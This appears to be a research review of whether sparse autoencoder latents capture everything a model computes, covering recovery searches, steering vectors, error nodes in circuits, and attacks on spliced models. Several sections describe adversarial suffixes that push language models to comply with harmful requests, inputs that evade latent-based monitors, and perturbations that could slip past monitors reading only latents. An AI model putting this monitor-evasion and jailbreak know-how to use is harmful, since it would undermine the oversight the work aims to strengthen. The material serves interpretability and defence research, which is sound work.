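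Another check is the size of the restored effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares editing a learned part of a state with copying the whole state from another input. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing one learned direction just before the output moved the log odds of the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Much of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the original effect instead of rewarding larger effects. A recovery search could likewise aim for the model's original logit difference. Cui and colleagues count restored names, which can't show whether the search has overshot that difference.

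### Controls

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits image generators with some of the controls that the recovery study lacks. The models had been edited to stop drawing a particular thing, such as a cat or a truck. The team selected SAE latents that responded to the object in the original model but much less in the edited one, and combined them into a direction to add during generation. The direction was the same for every test scene, so the method could not tailor it to each image.

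With one rule for choosing layers, an automatic detector found the erased object in 68 percent of images on average. Random latents and latents for a different concept each brought it back in 4 percent. The result therefore depends on which latents go into the direction, not just on the size of the disturbance.

But these controls don't show that the edited model had retained the object. The direction came from the original model and could produce the object even when the prompt didn't mention it. Some images had cat fur but no cat. In a fresh test with the settings fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, and none for random latents. Shi, Wei and colleagues accept that the model may have synthesized the object from the information they supplied.

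Three controls would make the name task in GPT-2 a better test of completeness. Cui and colleagues report none of them.

The most important search would hold all the latents fixed. It would move only in directions orthogonal to the encoder directions of every active latent, and stop whenever an inactive latent reached its threshold. If the search still restored the correct name, the latents could not be sufficient to determine the model's output across all the states an experimenter can write into the model.

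Another check is to hold random sets of latents fixed and compare the shortest successful perturbations. By the earlier calculation, fixing 50 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would leave a randomly oriented gradient with about 97 percent of its length, so the search should succeed for almost any small set. The chosen latents would matter only if fixing them made recovery noticeably harder than fixing random ones.

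The remaining control is to search for a behavior the model never had, such as answering with a name absent from the prompt. If producing "Alice" requires a perturbation no larger than producing "Mary" does, then restoring "Mary" is not evidence that the clamped state had retained it. The two searches should start from equal logit gaps, because the prompt already makes "Mary" more likely.

A successful vector should also be tested on other prompts. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of suppressed features in a toy model, requires both positive and negative tests before it counts a feature as recovered. In the name task, a vector fitted to a prompt whose answer is "Mary" could be added to a prompt whose answer is "John". If the model outputs "Mary", the vector carries a particular name. If it outputs "John", the vector has probably restored the process that selects the correct name. Even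 then, the restored state may be one that no input produces.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors raise a related problem, though finding them doesn't require a search. A steering vector is usually the average difference between activations on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that don't. Adding it to a model's activations makes the behavior more likely. Researchers have passed steering vectors through SAEs to see which latents they contain, but the reconstructions often failed to steer the model. These failures don't necessarily show that the dictionary lacks the relevant directions.

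Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, trace much of the problem to the procedure. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. They passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE and compared its code with the code for a vector of zeros. The most active latent had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and the next had values of 36.3 and 35.9. The list of latents mostly reflected the encoder's biases and contained almost nothing about corrigibility.

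This happens because a steering vector is unlike the inputs the SAE was trained on. It has a much smaller norm than an activation, so the encoder's biases dominate. Scaling it up doesn't solve the problem, because the biases offset large components that real activations contain whatever the text. Subtracting one activation from another removes those components, but the encoder still applies the biases.

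Latent values also can't be negative, while a difference between activations can point away from a latent's direction. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 percent were more active on the prompts without the behavior. The SAE gives such a latent a value of zero, the same as an irrelevant latent, and may activate an unrelated one instead. For example, one latent that fired on the prompts without the behavior had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that rarely fired on either kind. The encoder treated pointing away from the first as pointing toward the second, so the SAE activated the wrong latent.

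Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the unfamiliar inputs by training a small SAE on activation differences. They leave out the decoder bias and don't center the data, so each reconstruction is a sum of learned directions. Latent values still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate latent for the opposite direction. They report that steering with the learned directions has consistent and distinguishable effects. Because this is a new dictionary, the result does not show whether the original one covers the steering vector.

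Decreases in a latent's value are also hard to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that moving an activation along randomly chosen decoder directions, all with positive weights, can switch off latents that were active. So if adding a steering vector lowers a latent's value, the drop may be a side effect of overlap with the directions the vector adds, rather than the result of a component that suppresses that latent's feature.

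Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting their codes afterward. Both activations are then familiar inputs, and the difference between the codes can be negative. The same step would also divide the steering vector v into a part that the dictionary describes and a part that it misses:

v = average of W_dec(z₊ − z₋) + average of (e₊ − e₋)

Here z₊ and e₊ are the code and error for a prompt that shows the behavior, and z₋ and e₋ are those for its partner. An experimenter could steer the model with the code part or the error part alone, and check which latents change when the error part is added. If the error part steered the model while the code stayed the same, it would be a latent-preserving perturbation. It would be built entirely from the errors on real prompts, so no optimizer could have introduced the behavior.

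## Whether altered inputs escape the latents

Perturbing the input avoids the worry that no real input would produce the perturbed state. Most research on input perturbations concerns adversarial examples. Researchers have passed some of these through SAEs, usually to study or stop attacks, but the results also help show whether the attacks act through the latents or through the reconstruction error.

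### Attacked images passed through an SAE

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision model that matches images to text labels. The model has one activation for each image patch and one for an extra "CLS" token, which it uses to classify the image. Public SAEs for this model encode a 768-dimensional activation with 49,152 latents.

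The experiment used 10,000 pairs of images. CLIP classified the original in each pair correctly and misclassified the attacked version, whose pixel values differed from the original's by at most 0.02. Stevinson and colleagues inserted an SAE at one layer at a time. As a control, they repeated this with images containing random noise.

| Share classified correctly | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
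|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked images | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Images with random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Almost all the attacked images still failed after splicing, so these ordinary attacks seem to act mostly through the latents. If they had acted only through the error, splicing would have removed their effect, and the attacked images would have scored about as well as the originals.

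The table also limits how many of the pairs could have had equal codes. Two images with the same code must get the same answer from the spliced model. At layer 2, that model classified 99 percent of the originals correctly but only 2 percent of the attacked images, so the codes must have differed in at least 97 percent of the pairs. The same subtraction gives at least 98 percent at layers 5 and 8, and at least 75 percent at layer 11.

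These limits assume that the splice replaced the activations at every position. Some of the public SAEs are for the CLS token and others for patches. If the splice covered only the CLS token, an attack at layer 2, 5 or 8 could have reached later layers through the patches without passing through the SAE. Layer 11 is the last layer (the count starts at 0), which leaves little room for such a bypass, so its limit of 75 percent is the safest of the four.

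The 11 percent of attacked images that recovered at layer 11 are harder to interpret. The error may have carried part of the attack. But splicing at this layer also made 14 percent of the correct answers wrong, so it evidently moved many activations across a boundary between classes. Some attacked images probably lay just beyond the boundary of their correct class, and the same disturbance could have moved them back. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the SAE may filter out a little of the attack, but describe their SAE analysis as preliminary.

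Even at the earlier layers, the results show only that the attacked code is enough to cause the failure. The attacked image's error might have been enough as well. Combining codes and errors from the two images would separate these possibilities. At layer 8, the known accuracies are:

| | No error | Original image's error | Attacked image's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image's code | 0.99 | 1.00 | not measured |
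| Attacked image's code | 0.01 | not measured | 0.00 |

If the model still answered correctly when the original code was combined with the attacked error, the attack would depend on the latents alone. If it answered incorrectly, the error would also be enough to produce the attack's effect, and a monitor that reads only latents would detect the attack only if it changed the latents too.

The main argument of the paper gives a reason to expect attacks to appear in the latents. When features overlap, the model's reading of feature j is

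a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. An attack can combine small amounts of many features whose interference all favors the wrong class. In small artificial networks with known features, the attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the perturbation that the overlaps predict. If attacks on large models work in the same way, they consist of ordinary features in unusual combinations, and a good dictionary has latents for those features. Each feature may change only slightly, however, so high thresholds could still hide part of an attack.

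### Adversarial suffixes in spliced language models

Splicing has a much larger effect on attacks against language models. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) spliced an SAE into a middle layer of six language models and tested about 218 harmful requests on each. When they produced suffixes separately for the original and spliced models, the median success rate was 55.0 percent for the originals and 19.05 percent for the spliced models. With a second kind of suffix, the rates were 19.35 and 9.7 percent.

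Comparing the same suffixes with and without the splice better shows what the error contributes. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with when given suffixes of the first kind made for the original model.

| Model | Request alone, original | Request alone, spliced | With suffix, original | With suffix, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 |
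| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 |
| Overall | 30.9 | 16.0 | 59.4 | 17.5 |

Splicing roughly halved compliance with requests that had no suffix, so part of the drop is unrelated to the attack. But splicing also removed nearly all of the suffixes' own effect, reducing the increase in compliance they caused from 28.5 percentage points in the original models to 1.5 points in the spliced ones.

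The suffixes may have acted largely through the reconstruction error, which splicing deletes. Or they may have been so closely fitted to the original models that almost any disturbance would have stopped them from working.

Several results favor the second explanation. Suffixes made for one original model had a median success rate of only 8.75 percent on the others, so they depend on details of the model they were made for. Saiyed and colleagues also cite an earlier defense that adds random noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model. The noise reduced the success rate of the same kind of suffix on another model, Vicuna, from 94 percent to zero, even though random noise does not target information that an SAE misses.

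Splicing also had less effect on jailbreak prompts from public collections, which were not fitted to these models. Their average success rate fell from 23.2 to 16.0 percent according to one automatic classifier and from 44.8 to 41.4 percent according to another, and the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

In the spliced models, only the latents carry information past the spliced layer, so suffixes made for those models test what the latents can transmit. These suffixes raised compliance from 1.8 to 38.1 percent in Gemma 2 9B and from 8.3 to 23.9 percent in Gemma 2 2B, but did not raise it in Mistral or either Llama model. The latents can therefore transmit this kind of effect in some models, although the original suffixes may have worked by a different route.

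The effect of splicing also depends on the layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, suffixes made for the original model succeeded 58.8 percent of the time without an SAE. The rate was zero with an SAE at layer 7, 32.4 percent at layer 19 and 59.6 percent at layer 23. At layer 23, the latents alone were therefore enough to preserve the success rate. Perhaps the model had already turned the suffix's effect into something the latents cover, such as a signal to comply. But the error an SAE introduces at layer 23 also has fewer later layers in which to grow, which could also explain the result.

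Varying the sparsity doesn't answer the question either. In Gemma 2 9B, the original suffixes succeeded 0.9 percent of the time with about 11 active latents per token and 21.2 percent of the time with about 310. But a sparser code generally leaves a larger error, so splicing in the reconstruction both deletes more information and disturbs the model more.

Saiyed and colleagues favor a third description, in which the sparse code is a bottleneck that limits the states a suffix can produce. To test whether the error specifically matters, they could keep the original activations and add a disturbance with the same norm as the error, such as a rescaled difference between two real activations. If the suffixes failed as often as they do under splicing, their failure under splicing would not be evidence that they work through the error.

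### Detecting attacks from the latents

If an attack left the latents unchanged, no detector that relies only on them could detect it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes such a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes both images and text. The detector's SAEs have 32,768 latents, 64 of them active per token. The method selects the 256 latents that respond more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones, then flags any image that activates more of them than about 98 percent of clean images do.

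With SAEs at three layers, the detector caught 97.0 percent of attacked images, and 97.7 percent of the images it flagged were attacked. These figures fell only to 96.2 and 93.1 percent when the images used to select latents came from a different collection, such as photographs instead of medical images. A similar detector that used the full activations caught nearly every attack across collections, but only 71.4 percent of the images it flagged were attacked. The attacks thus changed the latents in a way that carried over well to new images.

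The selected latents did less well on new attacks. In one test, latents selected using one attack method were tested on images altered by another. On a set of photographs, SAEs at the first vision layer caught 91 percent of the attacks, but those at a later layer, where visual information passes to the language model, caught only 35 percent. The later-layer result covers only 256 selected latents, and other latents at that layer may have changed.

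The size of the reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked images. This is weak evidence that the attacks leave the error unchanged, because a perturbation can change the error's direction without changing its size.

Language model SAEs also respond to adversarial suffixes. Saiyed and colleagues compared the most active latents on pairs of texts, dividing the number of latents the two texts share by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 0.09 between a suffix and random text, 0.33 between two random texts, and 0.36 between two suffixes. The results show most clearly that suffixes and random text activate largely different latents. Saiyed and colleagues emphasize that suffixes share more latents with each other than with random text, but random texts overlap with each other almost as much as suffixes do.

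A latent can respond to an attack without passing the attack's effect on to the model's output. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tested one such latent in models that control a robot from camera images. They placed a disruptive patch in the robot's view at intervals and found several latents that switched on and off with it. Whenever a separate probe on the model's activations detected an attack, they suppressed the latent that tracked the patch most consistently.

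One model completed 54.4 percent of its tasks without the patch and 26.0 percent when the patch appeared ten times per attempt. Suppressing the latent raised this to 32.4 percent, recovering a little under a quarter of the loss. A second model completed 41.4 percent without the patch and 6.2 percent with it, and suppression raised this only to 7.6 percent. The patch therefore caused most of the drop through something else, which could be other latents, the error or both. Suppressing the latent all the time reduced the first model's success rate without a patch to 35.2 percent, so the model also uses the latent when no patch is present.

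None of these attacks was designed to leave the latents unchanged. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found altered inputs that changed a language model's behavior without triggering detectors based on SAE latents. But an input can evade a detector and still change the latents, because many different sets of latent values can get the same detector score.

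### Why edits seldom leave the code unchanged

Ordinary edits to text change many latents even when they hardly affect the meaning. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word in each prompt with a synonym, without trying to disrupt the SAE, only 66 to 73 percent of the most active latents stayed the same. When they searched for the most disruptive single token, the overlap fell to between 20 and 30 percent. Probes on the language model's activations could still detect the prompt's general subject or sentiment, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. A search for an altered input with the same latent activations would have to avoid or cancel all these incidental changes.

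*Beyond a Bag of Features* shows that adding content can also switch latents off. Its experiments compare the latents active on a noun, such as "shovel", with those active on the same noun after one to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. This suggests that latents don't simply list an object's properties, because then "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

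Quite small changes may have switched off many of these latents. Of those active at an earlier layer, about 80 percent had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. The loss is probably only partly due to overlapping latent directions and to more specific latents replacing general ones. SAEs designed to reduce such replacement showed similar trends.

These results make it unlikely that a random edit would preserve a whole code, but they don't rule out an edit that does. Li and colleagues made the closest attempt when they searched for single-token edits that would bring one prompt's latents closer to those of an unrelated prompt. The best edits nearly doubled the overlap from a starting level below about 30 percent, so a large share of the latents still differed.

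Changing a model's output without changing its latents should be easier with images than with text. Replacing a token abruptly changes the activation at its position, and the latents there will usually reflect the new word. Pixels, however, can change by small amounts. A 224 by 224 color image contains 150,528 values, while CLIP ViT-B/32 has 50 activations of 768 dimensions at each layer, or 38,400 values. The image therefore has nearly four times as many adjustable values as there are activation values to control. Small pixel changes could then move the activations along directions the dictionary doesn't encode, unless earlier layers suppress movement in those directions.

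### A test with the whole code held fixed

No one appears to have published a search for inputs that change a model's output while keeping all of an SAE's latents fixed. The invariance-based image examples described earlier keep the classifier's own outputs fixed. In their recovery study, Cui and colleagues searched over activations rather than inputs, and fixed only some latents. A direct test could use image labeling or another harmless task, because it would test the dictionary rather than any particular behavior.

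The experimenter would need to compare every latent's value at every token position after a complete layer. Balogh notes that exact equality is too strict for computed codes and recommends counting pairs whose codes differ by less than a chosen margin.

Splicing can test whether the remaining difference in the codes matters. The experimenter would run both inputs through the original model and the spliced one. If the original model's answers differ but the spliced model's probabilities are nearly identical, the small difference in the codes is unlikely to explain the change. The spliced model must also handle the unaltered input well, as CLIP did with SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8, because its agreement on the two inputs is weak evidence if it answers everything poorly.

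Four controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- **A random encoder.** The same search should be run against an encoder with random weights and equally many active latents, because sparsity alone creates unencoded directions. A good dictionary should force the search to make much larger changes than the random encoder does.
- **Changes not aimed at the output.** Some input changes should preserve the code and match the successful ones in size, but without any search for a different answer. If they alter the output just as often, the search has found nothing special.
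- **A planted gap.** The experimenter should delete latents that matter to the task and confirm that the search can exploit the gap. Otherwise a failed search might only mean that the optimizer was too weak.
- **A second dictionary.** Another SAE for the same layer should encode the successful pairs. If its code changes, the omission belongs to the first dictionary and not to sparse dictionaries in general.

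The pre-activations would also show whether a well-aligned latent came close to its threshold or whether the dictionary probably had no latent for the change.

A similar test could avoid optimization. Balogh's 600 pairs of edited sentences include some that differ in the severity of a condition or the name of a drug. An experimenter could take the pairs whose codes differ least, ask the language model a question whose answer depends on how the two sentences differ, and see whether its answers change.

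Pairs that differ in a negation or a severity are more likely to reveal a real gap than Balogh's example of "3 doses" and "8 doses". The doses pair may produce similar codes at the end of the sentence, but the model can still get the number from the digit's own token. The meaning of a negation or a severity is less tied to any one token. If two ordinary sentences had nearly the same codes at every position but the model answered them differently, and the spliced model did not distinguish them, the code would be insufficient on natural text.

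## How much causal work error nodes do in feature circuits

In circuit studies, researchers look for the internal parts of a model that produce a behavior it already shows on ordinary prompts. When those parts are latents, researchers usually keep the error nodes as well, and can ablate them or copy them from one prompt to another like any other node. Circuit studies therefore measure how the error affects the model's behavior on natural text, which adversarial attacks and optimized vectors do not.

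### The error in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. In their graph, each latent at each token position is a node, and so is each SAE's error at that position. To find the nodes that matter for a behavior, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The indirect effect of a node is

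m(first prompt, with the node set to its value on the second prompt) − m(first prompt)

Here m is a score such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients because the graph has too many nodes to test one at a time. The circuit consists of the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold.

For an error node, this measurement comes close to the direct test of sufficiency proposed earlier. It keeps the latents of "The teacher" and adds the error from "The teachers", but there is no check that the encoder returns the same latents for the combination.

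To evaluate a whole circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. If M scores 5, ∅ scores 1 and the circuit scores 4, then the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the latents, because each error node counts as one node but is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the attention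 and MLP error nodes did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the effects with a modified gradient, found the same pattern. The difference makes sense, because an error in an MLP's output affects only what that MLP adds, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the model passes on.

"Removing" an error node here means replacing it with its average at the same token position, the control suggested earlier for splicing experiments. The resulting damage suggests that residual-stream errors carry information that varies between prompts. However, combining an average error with one prompt's latents may still produce a state unlike those the model normally processes.

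The error nodes can't produce the behavior on their own, though. When Marks and colleagues ablated only a few latents from the circuit and left every error node in place, the model could no longer do the task.

Another of their experiments suggests that errors carry little of some kinds of information. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Of the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, they ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, where 50 percent is chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. If the errors stayed in place, as they do elsewhere in the method, they can have carried very little of the gender information that the classifier used.

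### Error nodes in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, develops a related method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The method uses this dictionary to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely next tokens and the errors in the predicted MLP outputs. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another.

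Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Each is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, so the graph doesn't show what caused the error. A researcher who traces an answer backward has to stop at an error node.

To measure how much influence comes from error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. They then compute two scores:

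- **Completeness** is the share of nodes' inputs that do not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that strongly influence the output.
- **The replacement score** is the share of total path strength that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes.

They give both scores for one example prompt, with 10 million latents in each dictionary. The last column is 1 minus the replacement score.

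| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score | Path strength from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because their paths differ in length. If 80 percent of every node's input comes from tokens and latents, a path of n edges keeps about 0.8ⁿ of its strength. In another example, the average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Those lengths would give 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured scores. A modest error at each step can therefore account for most of the influence on an answer that takes many steps to compute.

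These shares are not measured effects, so removing an error node with 10 percent of the path strength would not necessarily change the output by 10 percent. The scores use absolute values, so two error nodes that cancel each other both count in full.

The share also depends heavily on the prompt. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with misspelled words and scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They note that the prompt was unlike typical text, on which the transcoder works better. Model auditors would probably be especially interested in such prompts.

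Published diagrams omit the error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues also prune weak nodes to make the graphs readable. When they counted the pruned nodes as errors, one graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes that their default setting keeps.

### Why an exact match can still mispredict

Ameisen and colleagues use two versions of the model with its transcoder. One, the full replacement model, leaves out the errors at every layer. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the full replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes easier prompts.

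The local replacement model adds the errors back and fixes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for one prompt. On that prompt, it reproduces every activation and output exactly. Attribution graphs describe this local model. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a study of GPT-2 small by the interpretability company Goodfire, also distinguishes the local model from the replacement model without these changes.

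As with SAEs, adding the errors back guarantees that the local model matches the original model only while the activations are unchanged. Suppose an intervention changes the true MLP output from x_hat + e to x_hat' + e'. The local model keeps the old error and uses x_hat' + e, so it is wrong by e' − e even if it predicts the new latents perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it farther away.

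They tested this by making the same perturbations in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers. The sizes of the changes were much less accurate than their directions, and larger dictionaries made the sizes even less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization causes much of the size error, so the frozen errors may cause only part of it.

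Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examines the frozen error more directly. The main experiments use TopK SAEs at two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M, each with 16 active latents per token. Li set one latent at the earlier layer to zero and predicted how the later layer's latents would change. The set of active latents at the later layer changed in 84 percent of cases, although a standard attribution graph treats that set as fixed.

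Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the pre-activations and then selects the top 16 again. This reduced the median error in the predicted latent changes from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

Although the margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, it was worse at predicting the model's behavior. Li put each set of predicted latents into the model, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and measured the predicted change in the model's preference for the correct verb. Over 4,893 interventions, the mean error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for a baseline that always predicted no change.

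For example, suppose a TopK SAE has k = 1 and two latents, whose encoder and decoder directions are the two axes. An intervention lowers the activation's first entry from 1.0 to 0.8.

| | Latents | Error | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | (1.0, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| After the intervention | (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Correct new latents with the old error | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1.8) |
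| Old active set with the old error | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) |

The activation barely changes, but the first entry moves from the code to the error and the second moves from the error to the code. Combining the correct new latents with the old error therefore counts the second entry twice and omits the first. Keeping the old active set gives the right activation, even though the latents are wrong.

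The real SAEs behave similarly. When Li decoded the latents that had switched on or off, the result was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change in activation, and a change in the error canceled the excess. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise smoothly from zero, the ratio was only 0.045. The behavioral result comes from one task and one pair of TopK SAEs in a small model, but the double counting should affect any dictionary whose latents switch on abruptly.

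The same issue affects how to read *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which holds the errors fixed at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B whenever it ablates latents. On its task prompts, the error was 6 percent of the variance at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22. The fixed errors still carry information from the original prompt after the ablation, which could preserve a behavior. But fixing them also removes any effect the ablation would normally have by changing the errors.

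The main results are that circuits of latents were about as specific to their tasks as circuits of neurons, and that both were inconsistent across prompts. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task more than ablating another task's circuit did, by an average of 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for latents and 29.7 percent for neurons. Units that recurred across prompts for the same task made up 17.3 percent of a typical prompt's circuit for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons. The experiments keep the errors in place throughout, so these figures don't measure what the errors contribute.

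On the indirect object task, the fixed errors were not enough to preserve the correct answer. Ablating the most important tenth of each prompt's own latents, with the original errors still present, lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the prompts' circuits, however, left accuracy at 100 percent.

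### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues studied what error nodes do in one circuit in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. In their prompts, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with a verb that agrees with the subject, "girls", and not with the nearer noun.

In an existing circuit diagram for this task, important error nodes at the last token formed a chain across layers, each strongly connected to the next, that led toward a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. This suggested that the errors might be early stages in computing that latent.

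Before testing this, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues found that average faithfulness can be misleading because the denominator of the formula is close to zero when the model has little preference for either verb. If the full model scores 1.2 and the empty circuit scores 1.0, a circuit that scores 2.0 has a faithfulness of 5. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. On these prompts, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes was 0.526 instead of 0.833. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

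The main experiment replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with averages at every layer except the final two, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values, with the errors still ablated, raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. This recovered roughly 70 to 80 percent of the faithfulness lost to the ablation. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

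In other ablations, replacing errors with their averages at a few neighboring layers in the first half of the model usually did little damage. Doing this at layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3, the largest drop for any eight neighboring layers.

The restoration result fits the hypothesis that errors affect the verb mainly by helping to compute latents at layers 18 and 19. But Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues point out that the result doesn't prove this, because the errors may also act through a separate path that restoring the latents happens to compensate for. Restoring latents also shares a weakness with the recovery searches described earlier, because it puts information about the correct answer back into the model. A latent for plural subjects probably has a strong effect on the verb, so resetting it might repair the output whatever the original damage was.

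A useful control would be to damage the model in an unrelated way, such as by ablating enough early latents to cause the same loss of faithfulness, and then restore the same 25 latents. If performance recovered just as well, the recovery would show that these latents matter for the verb, but not that the errors help compute them.

### Computation spread across layers

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues base their hypothesis on an idea from Anthropic called cross-layer superposition. A model may compute a feature over several layers, each adding part of it to the residual stream. An SAE at the last of these layers may have a latent for the finished feature, while the SAEs at earlier layers have none for the partial results, which stay in the error.

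In the simplest version, three layers each add 0.4 along one direction, so the activation's component along it is 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. If the SAE at each layer has a latent for this direction with a threshold of 1, only the last one switches on. Removing the first layer's contribution changes the components to 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The codes at the first two layers stay the same, but the latent at the third never switches on. (Partial results in a real model might point in different directions from the finished feature.)

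If the errors work this way, a perturbation can preserve the latents at one layer and still change the latents at a later one. The first layer's latents would not be enough to detect the change, but a monitor that read the latents at every layer could still detect it. Errors that reach the output without affecting any later latents would be a more serious problem.

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first is that the errors contain complete features that the SAEs have not learned. They find this odd, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss a feature for something as common as verb agreement. But the SAEs share a training method, and the residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so the SAEs could easily all miss the same feature. The second is that the errors contain a redundant mechanism left over from earlier in training. The large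 effect of ablating the errors counts against this, since a backup mechanism should matter less.

A commenter on the post suggested that the errors might matter only because removing them puts the model in an unfamiliar state, a doubt that also applies to splicing. The commenter proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, since the nonlinear part may contain little besides the SAE's own mistakes. One of the researchers replied that copying error nodes from a prompt with the other verb form makes that form more likely. An error that only kept the activation looking normal would not favor a particular form. The commenter agreed that this made the objection much weaker, but said both explanations could be partly true.

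This result from copying errors is probably the study's best evidence that the model uses information in the errors, because they come from ordinary prompts and were not optimized to produce the other verb. As with the circuits of Marks and colleagues, however, the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had confirmed that the encoder still returned the original code.

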